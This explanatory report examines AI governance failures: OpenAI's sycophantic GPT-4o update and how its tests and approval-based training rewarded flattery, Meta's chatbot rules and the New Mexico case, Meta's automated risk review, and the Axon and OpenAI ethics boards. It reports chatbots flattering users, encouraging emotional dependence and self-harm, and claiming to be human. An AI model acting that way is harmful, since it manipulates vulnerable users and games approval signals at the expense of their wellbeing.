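Engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

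Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a vibe check on HH. A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

In OpenAI's slightly different account, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Experts had doubts before the launch in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether those experts had identified the problem. This matters because a specific warning is harder to dismiss than a feeling.

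OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results because of some testers' subjective impressions. They released it because the users who tried it had liked it, and the company later called this "the wrong call". The mistake was understandable, because the testers had no score to support their impressions and a few specialists' taste may differ from that of hundreds of millions of users.

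The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model trained to win approval should do well on that test whether its answers are better or just more flattering. Return visits don't distinguish better answers from flattery either. Only the vibe check, which had the least formal authority of the four checkpoints, detected the problem.

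Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but OpenAI doesn't say who approved it. Georgetown Law's reviewers asked who did, and what scores a model needed for release. They also noted that many safety researchers had left OpenAI in the previous year and that the company had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing. They don't show that either contributed to this failure. More time for the existing tests might not have helped, since none of them measured sycophancy.

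### From release to rollback

The update was the default for only a few days:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the rollout. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff monitored early use while people posted examples of absurd praise. ChatGPT told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly.
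- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Friday 2 May:** It published the detailed post-mortem.

The previous version, called GG internally, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to return to an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GG remained the default until August.

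The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available too briefly to explain most of these crises, which continued through the spring and summer. The cases also can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or worsened one that had already begun. By February 2026 a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, breakdowns and a killing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI put engagement before safety. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was still improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

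### What OpenAI promised, and how it trained GPT-5

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or the testers' judgement. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. OpenAI had also promised in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback.

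The clearest change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes how the company took conversations typical of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal, which changed the training objective itself. OpenAI had also adjusted GPT-4o's system prompt, but it says system prompts affect a model less than training does.

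On a fixed set of test conversations scored for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common with the GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The A/B result is stronger evidence because it comes from real conversations, though OpenAI calls it preliminary. Scores on the fixed test may partly reflect training on a similar measure. Such training could also produce subtler flattery that the grader misses, and Georgetown Law cites experts who worry about sycophancy that is harder to detect.

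Outside researchers also found improvements. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, worked with Stanford psychiatrists and found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI updated the model again on 3 October with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations.

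It is harder to check what happened to the thumbs-up data. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback", but it gave no weights or method. A few days earlier, Georgetown Law had complained that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent verification.

### Time spent, daily users and "Code Orange"

OpenAI made the August statement about feedback in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said there that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that it tracked return visits over a day, a week and a month as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful.

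OpenAI later repeated the first part of this position when it introduced advertising. One of its listed principles was that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

Turley told the New York Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was "controversial at the time" because researchers didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the product team treated daily and weekly return rates as an important measure.

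In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an announcement to all employees. Four of them told the newspaper that he said OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

The target doesn't contradict OpenAI's statements about time spent, because a person counts as a daily user whether they ask one question a day or talk to ChatGPT for five hours. But daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had done so well, and it doesn't distinguish someone who comes back each morning for help with Spanish homework from someone who comes back because the chatbot agrees that their family is against them. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because in its own month-long study of 981 people, run with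 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because lonely people use ChatGPT more.

Growth targets are normal for a consumer business, and nothing in the reported memo shows that OpenAI relaxed a safeguard to meet this one. Hannah Wong, a company spokeswoman, said the aim was to help users "thrive and reach their goals".

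In December, Altman declared a "code red" after Google released a strong competing model. He asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Wall Street Journal). These signals included one-click feedback of the kind that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from using these signals. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the earlier increase in daily users as a "wow" bump.

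The blogger ziyunli quotes more of the same article, including how OpenAI had used these signals. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they were popular. Engineers kept using the method for later updates despite warnings from some staff that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

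Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted ChatGPT at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on which of two answers people prefer. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, gave a milder explanation of the alert, saying in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used such declarations to focus staff on one topic. The pressure for growth continued into 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had missed an internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

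### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement notice that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered some of the warmth people had liked.

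People briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal another reason: officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. Munmun De Choudhury, a member of OpenAI's well-being council, said GPT-4o had "kept a lot of people glued to it".

GPT-4o's remaining users were 0.1% of the total, which *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated could mean about 100,000 people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the model's retirement. Some users said it had helped them enormously. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. These accounts can't show that GPT-4o was safe overall, but they show why a company can't treat every sign of attachment as a fault.

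OpenAI said feedback from these users had also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which replaced GPT-4o, including the options to make ChatGPT friendlier or more enthusiastic. These options kept OpenAI's earlier promise to give users more control over the chatbot's personality, but they also let people who want constant encouragement ask for more of it.

### Can behaviour now block a launch?

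OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) confirms that the company expanded its standard pre-release checks to cover mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The first of these tests used fixed conversations. From March 2026 the company also used simulated users, whose messages change in response to the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that these simulations can reveal problems that emerge only during long exchanges.

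The table gives the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance in deliberately difficult conversations. The "Instant" models are faster and meant for everyday chat.

| New model | Kind of test | Version used for comparison | New model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Fixed conversations | 98.6% (GPT-5, October version) | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Simulated users | 95.2% (GPT-5.2) | 99.2% |
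| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Simulated users | 99.5% (GPT-5.3) | 96.3% |

OpenAI released two of these three models with lower scores than the versions they followed. The drop for GPT-5.5 wasn't statistically significant, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that tests with real users found no increase in bad responses. GPT-5.1 still did far better than the August version of GPT-5, which had scored 68.8%, but early data from real users also suggested, with low confidence, that it did worse than the October version. OpenAI had described GPT-5.1 Instant as "more conversational", and released the model while continuing to investigate.

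Releasing a model after a small drop can be reasonable, especially if it improves in other ways. Readers know about the drops only because OpenAI published them, which is an improvement on April 2025. But the company didn't publish a minimum score alongside these results, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped a release. The reports on the three Instant models also have no separate sycophancy results like those for GPT-5. OpenAI may still run those tests internally, but readers can't use these reports to compare the newer models with GPT-4o on sycophancy.

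OpenAI has worked on some related habits. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reported that the company was reducing "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, presumably lines that hint at more to keep the user talking. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with versions of GPT-5.6, according to its announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

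For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) links these tests to the model's hacking skills and its ability to act without supervision. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18, and OpenAI's policy is that the model shouldn't encourage dependent relationships with users of any age. The main alignment results in the card's summary concern whether Astra respects security boundaries and stays within the tasks it has permission to do. A model could do well on all of these measures and still praise a user's bad business idea.

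## Meta's chatbot rules and automated risk review

OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Meta did have detailed written rules on how its chatbots could talk to children, but until August 2025 those rules allowed romantic conversations. Some of Meta's safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots more than a year earlier.

### A rulebook made of examples

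The rules were in an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots used it to decide which replies to treat as acceptable. Reuters saw a copy, and Global News published the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

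Each entry paired a kind of request with sample replies labelled acceptable or unacceptable. "Acceptable" was a minimum standard, and such replies weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to the document.

Some distinctions in the rules were very fine. A chatbot could write a false story about a living member of the British royal family if it added that the story was untrue. It couldn't use hate speech, but an exception let it demean people on the basis of race. One approved example was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. If a user asked for a picture of children fighting, the chatbot could show a boy punching a girl but not one girl impaling another. For one of several requests for sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift, the suggested substitute was a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

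Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to praise their attractiveness. One approved example involved an eight-year-old. Reuters quoted one limit, a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The ban didn't cover teenagers, and Meta already barred children under 13 from having Facebook or Instagram accounts.

Rules like these can affect the model itself as well as the filters around it. Suppose a contractor rating sample replies for training reads one in which the chatbot flirts with a 14-year-old. If the rulebook lists that kind of reply as acceptable, the contractor passes it, and training gives the model no reason to avoid it. The same thing could happen in testing. US senator Markey (2025) asked Meta whether its red teams used the rulebook. If they graded replies against it, they would have passed the flirtation too.

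### Meta's explanation

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages on children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked. He said the company prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged it had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised, and declined to share the new version. A representative also described the offending passages as hypothetical examples, not actual policy, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

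Staff and contractors were supposed to apply these examples, so they were policy even if they are called hypothetical. They may have been included by mistake, if somebody drafted bad examples and busy approvers didn't read every page. But as Engadget noted, the Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots could hold sexual conversations with minors, and Meta didn't remove the passages until four months later.

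Changing the written rules would not necessarily change how the chatbots behaved. Two weeks after the Reuters report, Common Sense Media (2025) published tests of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. The testers found that it discussed and encouraged self-harm, ignored requests for support and claimed to be a real person. Some of the tests may predate Meta's rule change, but most of these faults had little to do with the passages on romance.

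### What safety staff objected to

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. The case originally concerned addictive design and adults who preyed on children. In November 2025 Torrez won a ruling that Meta must also hand over chatbot records, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Meta had called handing them over so close to the trial "entirely infeasible".

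In January 2026 the court released internal messages that the state had filed. Reuters described them in a story that DZRH News published as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The headline reflects the state's allegation, but the messages are more mixed.

Senior Meta staff raised concerns about the company's companion chatbots in early 2024, when it released them. In January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults have romantic conversations with chatbots that played minors. He didn't think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because it sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted the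 products to be known for that.

The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, is second-hand, since the state's filing cited nothing he wrote. In February 2024 an employee reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations.

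In March, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's. The two also mentioned work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to impose reasonable safeguards. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to younger users and that adults shouldn't be able to create underage chatbots for romance.

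Stone is right about those two instructions, and the second matched what Sinha and Davis had asked for. But safety staff lost the argument over parental controls. A ban on "explicit" conversations for younger teenagers also doesn't rule out romantic ones, which the rulebook later permitted. The reported messages don't show who wrote the rulebook's passages on children, and because one side in a lawsuit selected them, they can't show everything executives considered.

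Meta announced new parental controls in October 2025. In January 2026 it stopped teenagers from using its AI characters until a version with the controls was ready. Employees had reportedly tried and failed to get parental controls nearly two years earlier.

The evidence at trial also included results from Meta's red teaming, which Axios reported in *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Finding such faults before release is a red team's job, so a bad result doesn't by itself show that the programme is weak. It would count heavily against Meta only if the company had then released the product without fixing the faults.

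### The verdict and the judgment

In the first of the trial's two phases, a jury decided whether Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms. Meta argued that it had told the public about the risks: "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone" (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*). The jury found Meta liable on 24 March 2026 after one day of deliberations, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks. They settled on 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

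In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that the platforms were a public nuisance (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Polluting a river is a typical example. Meta's experts had testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid thought the experts had looked at too little of the evidence, and found that Meta had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers.

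Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had wanted the fund to cover 15 years of work, but he allowed five and reduced the amount further because other social media companies shared the responsibility. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, compares the fund to paying for an environmental clean-up.

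The penalty and the fund add up to $942 million. Very little of the case behind that figure was about AI companions. Biedscheid gave chatbots one paragraph in his findings of fact, based on an expert's testimony about how adults and teenagers could misuse them, and most of the rest concerned feeds, notifications and contact between adults and children. (The $25 billion that Meta must pay New Mexico under an October 2026 verdict belongs to a separate case about Facebook privacy, covered in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).)

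The New Mexico Department of Justice promises "five years of court-supervised reform" in its summary, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), but the supervision will be fairly light. The state asked for an independent child safety monitor. Judge Biedscheid refused because he found the state's account of what the monitor would check, and against what standard, "extremely vague". Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can go back to court if it finds a breach. Biedscheid may still appoint a monitor for a particular requirement if the two sides keep disputing it.

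Meta said it would appeal, which would pause the five-year period if the company pays a bond. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reported that the new measures had no deadline and would protect only children in New Mexico. Before the ruling, Meta's lawyers had argued that building separate apps for one state made no economic or engineering sense, and the company had threatened to withdraw from New Mexico, according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*.

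### What the order changes

| Subject | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | No romantic or sexualised interactions with users under 18; none with adults that involve a minor, real or simulated |
| Push notifications to under-18s | None from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, except urgent alerts and messages from people the user is connected to |
| Counts of "likes" | Hidden from under-18s unless a parent agrees to show them |
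| Time | No more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined for each user under 18 |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Recommendation algorithms | No redesign, but Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it |
| Internal engagement targets | Nothing |

The chatbot order is an output control, and the part about adults resembles what Sinha and Davis wanted in January 2024. Biedscheid dismissed the argument that people had used the chatbots in ways Meta didn't intend. He wrote that the company had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get round its safety tools, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that they misused chatbots too.

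The order will work only if Meta knows who is under 18. Biedscheid largely adopted the company's proposals for estimating ages, partly because federal law restricts the data it can collect from young children, but he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". If Meta's software misclassifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the chatbot may treat her as one. There is also some doubt about WhatsApp, where Meta also offers chatbots. Biedscheid exempted WhatsApp from his orders because it doesn't recommend people or content, but that reason has no bearing on what a chatbot there might say to a child.

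The design changes would have a limited effect. The cap of 90 hours a month is about three hours a day. According to Meta's internal data, the heaviest 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spend at least 290 minutes a day on that platform, or about 145 hours a month. The cap would cut their time substantially, but it wouldn't affect a teenager who spends two and a half hours a day on the two platforms.

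Biedscheid agreed with the state that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations encourage problematic use. But he put no restrictions on autoplay or infinite scroll, and he didn't require Meta to redesign its recommendations. All three features determine how users see other people's posts, so he reasoned that an order might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech or with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He also thought it unfair to restrict Meta while its competitors kept the same features. Legislators can set rules for a whole industry, as some have begun to do for companion chatbots.

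The judgment contains unusually direct evidence of what Meta rewards. A diagram in an internal presentation from 2020 showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. Another internal presentation, from 2023, described the ranking of content for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, explained that such systems get better at whatever goal their developers set. He said Meta could give more weight to safety, ask users more often what they value, or measure that value over the long run instead of relying on very short experiments, which he found were common at the company.

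Biedscheid quoted this testimony and found that Meta's engagement features harmed teenagers, but he granted none of the changes to the algorithms' goals that the state had requested. He considered the requests too vague to enforce. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, and he wrote that granting the requests would be like putting the factory into receivership to reduce its emissions.

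Meta can therefore comply with the order and still judge a chatbot team by how often teenagers come back. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely 15-year-old that it is her best friend, and messages her at 9 p.m. to ask why she has been so quiet. The order doesn't appear to prohibit either, because the conversation isn't romantic or sexual and the message arrives before 10 p.m.

### From human reviewers to an instant decision

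Meta also checks new products and features for risk before launch, and for years people did nearly all of this work. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported on internal plans to change this. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) says that under the old system, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Current and former employees said that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required Meta to review products for privacy.

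Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases AI then gives an "instant decision", which identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met the requirements. A person may review the project if it involves a new kind of risk or if the team asks for more advice, but this no longer happens by default. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments in this way. (Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to send requirements to its teams, though people there still review sensitive uses.)

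Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human experts for new and complex issues. The documents showed that it was considering automation in some sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both could be true, because many decisions in a sensitive area are minor, such as where to put a button on a form for reporting abuse. But safety then depends on how well the system recognises decisions that aren't minor. It might miss one if, for example, a team that lets a chatbot remember teenagers' conversations describes the project as a change to data storage. Products for the European Union are a partial exception, since an internal announcement said Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of those decisions.

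Meta published its own account in March 2026, Michel Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that Meta does tens of thousands of reviews a year. He says experts often used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. AI now completes much of the paperwork and finds the legal requirements that apply. It also scans proposals and code for problems before a product reaches testing, and monitoring continues after launch.

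In both accounts, AI handles the early stages while people concentrate on the unusual cases. The accounts are harder to reconcile on ordinary projects. According to NPR's documents, nobody outside the product team has to look at an ordinary project before launch, although Meta said it audits the automated decisions. Protti writes that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts are "double checking for accuracy". That could mean an expert reads each decision before launch, or experts check a sample afterwards. He also wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which fits the second reading better. Meta may have changed the system in the ten months between the two accounts, but Protti doesn't say what share of projects a person now reviews.

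### Speed, consistency and lost scrutiny

The case for automation is strongest where the requirements are already clear. Software can compare a new feature with the world's hundreds of data protection laws faster than a lawyer can. It should also treat similar projects alike, whereas two human reviewers may disagree. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could reduce duplicated work and that companies wanting both speed and quality would need more AI. She added that people still had to check those systems.

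Consistency is less attractive when the rule is wrong. If the questionnaire has no question about whether a feature could make a teenager emotionally dependent on a chatbot, every team that builds such a feature will get past it. A human reviewer with the same blind spot would miss the problem only in the projects they review, and a colleague might notice it. On the other hand, once Meta discovers the gap, it can fix the questionnaire for every team at once, which is much easier than retraining hundreds of reviewers.

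Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. If Meta carries out 30,000 reviews a year, and software decides 90% of them and wrongly clears 1% of those, 270 risky updates reach users each year. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and Meta might be able to show that they made more. Protti says that the new system produces "dramatically better outcomes", but he gives no error rate for the software or the people it replaced. He also doesn't say how often an audit has overturned an automated decision, which would be the most useful figure for judging the change.

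The product teams' incentives are a more serious problem. Under the new system, these teams fill in the questionnaire, confirm their own compliance and largely decide whether to ask for a human review. Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch, so they have a good reason not to ask if a review might delay the launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. A former executive said that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, creates higher risks.

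Human review can also fail. Lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist all approved the rules that let chatbots flirt with children, and a decent automated check might have flagged those passages. In the dispute over companion chatbots, by contrast, safety staff saw the risk early and explained it clearly. An automated review that recognised romantic chatbots for teenagers as a new kind of risk would have sent the product to people like Sinha and Davis, who already objected to part of it. Staff who wanted parental controls were told that the chief executive had decided against them, and a better questionnaire seems unlikely to have changed his mind.

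## Ethics advisory boards at Axon and OpenAI

Members of an outside advisory board usually have careers elsewhere, so they can object more freely than employees such as Meta's safety staff, who had to persuade executives they worked for. But they see only what the company shows them, and the company need not follow their advice. Axon and OpenAI both carried on with plans that most or all of their advisers opposed, and both later put those plans on hold.

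### What decides a board's power

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes the choices a company faces when it sets up such a board. The board can be part of the company or a separate legal entity. An internal board can more easily learn what the company is doing, but managers can dissolve it at any time. A separate body can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram, works this way.

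Even a contract has limits, because a company that breaks one usually has to pay compensation but doesn't have to obey the board. Rights attached to shares are stronger. At Anthropic, for example, a trust holds special shares that let it elect some of the company's directors. An ethics board usually has no such rights and can only advise. Schuett and colleagues also mention a middle option, letting a board delay a release.

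A board can fail before it starts work because of who is appointed to it. Google closed an external AI council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. If a company also chooses the replacements when members leave, it can gradually fill the board with people who agree with it.

Outside board members depend on the company for information, which it can share late or bury in long documents. The company may also pay them, which can make them reluctant to criticise it, though unpaid members are likely to have less time for the work. Publishing the board's advice matters most when its votes aren't binding, because public advice is harder for a company to ignore.

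### Axon's Taser drone and the board's vote

Axon makes the Taser, an electric stun weapon, and is the largest US producer of police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Axon paid each of them $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for every meeting they attended, plus travel.

The board had some early successes. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), its advice led Axon to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

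In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about ION, a planned Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. In *Axon's Project ION*, Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) describe the review that followed, which took more than a year. They include all nine board members who later resigned, so they give one side's account, although at least one of them had voted in Axon's favour.

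The board looked only at the use it found most persuasive. A Taser has a maximum range of 25 feet, so an officer facing an armed person often uses a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might save that person's life without endangering the officer.

Members first designed the safest pilot they could. A human would decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the rules. Legislators would have to authorise the police department's use of ION, and the public would see video of each incident. An independent auditor would check any AI that helped aim the weapon. Axon could disable the weapon if a customer misused it.

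Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. The evidence was mixed. In Chicago, officers who received Tasers used force 10% more often overall and didn't use their guns any less, though force declined after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often when some of them carried Tasers, but more aggressive officers may have signed up for Taser training first.

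In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard. The minority pointed out that US police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk. The majority doubted that police would follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. Florida agencies employ just under 1,100 previously fired officers in an average year. Axon could choose a good department for a pilot, but a successful pilot would lead to wider sales.

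### The announcement and the resignations

Later that month a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon announced that it was developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022) reported that the company was already working on targeting algorithms and, with a partner, on remote piloting.

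Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, compared the drones to fire sprinklers. They would stay in school ceilings until an operator launched one, using a network of cameras to find the attacker. Fortune (2022) reported that if the Taser failed, the drone could ram the attacker instead. Smith argued that the only existing answer to a mass shooter was "another person with a gun".

The board had never evaluated this use, and it had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance. Members also thought the plan was impractical. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working, and a drone can't open a classroom door. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors for the drones.

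Axon told the board about its plan for Taser-armed drones shortly before announcing it publicly, although it had promised to consult members before such decisions. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, said he had "begged" Smith to wait, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time, they said, Axon had rushed ahead while the board was urging caution.

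The same day, MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that the company was pausing the project. Smith said he had meant only to "initiate a conversation".

### What Axon did next

Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. A year later, The Markup found that Axon's website had no reports from the new council and no longer had the old board's reports.

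Smith didn't give up the idea. In January 2023 Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea, not a product, and a long way off (*Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*). That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company whose drones can carry a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. A charitable foundation that owned Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to end the Taser drone project. Axon replied that drones and longer-range Tasers together might avert up to 72% of fatal police shootings, but it didn't share the analysis behind the figure. In September 2023 it said it was still exploring the concept and had no such product for sale.

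Axon has since returned to facial recognition too. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras, six years after the company followed the board's advice against it. In an Associated Press report carried by the Daily Herald, Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. Friedman objected that there had been too little public debate, testing and expert scrutiny.

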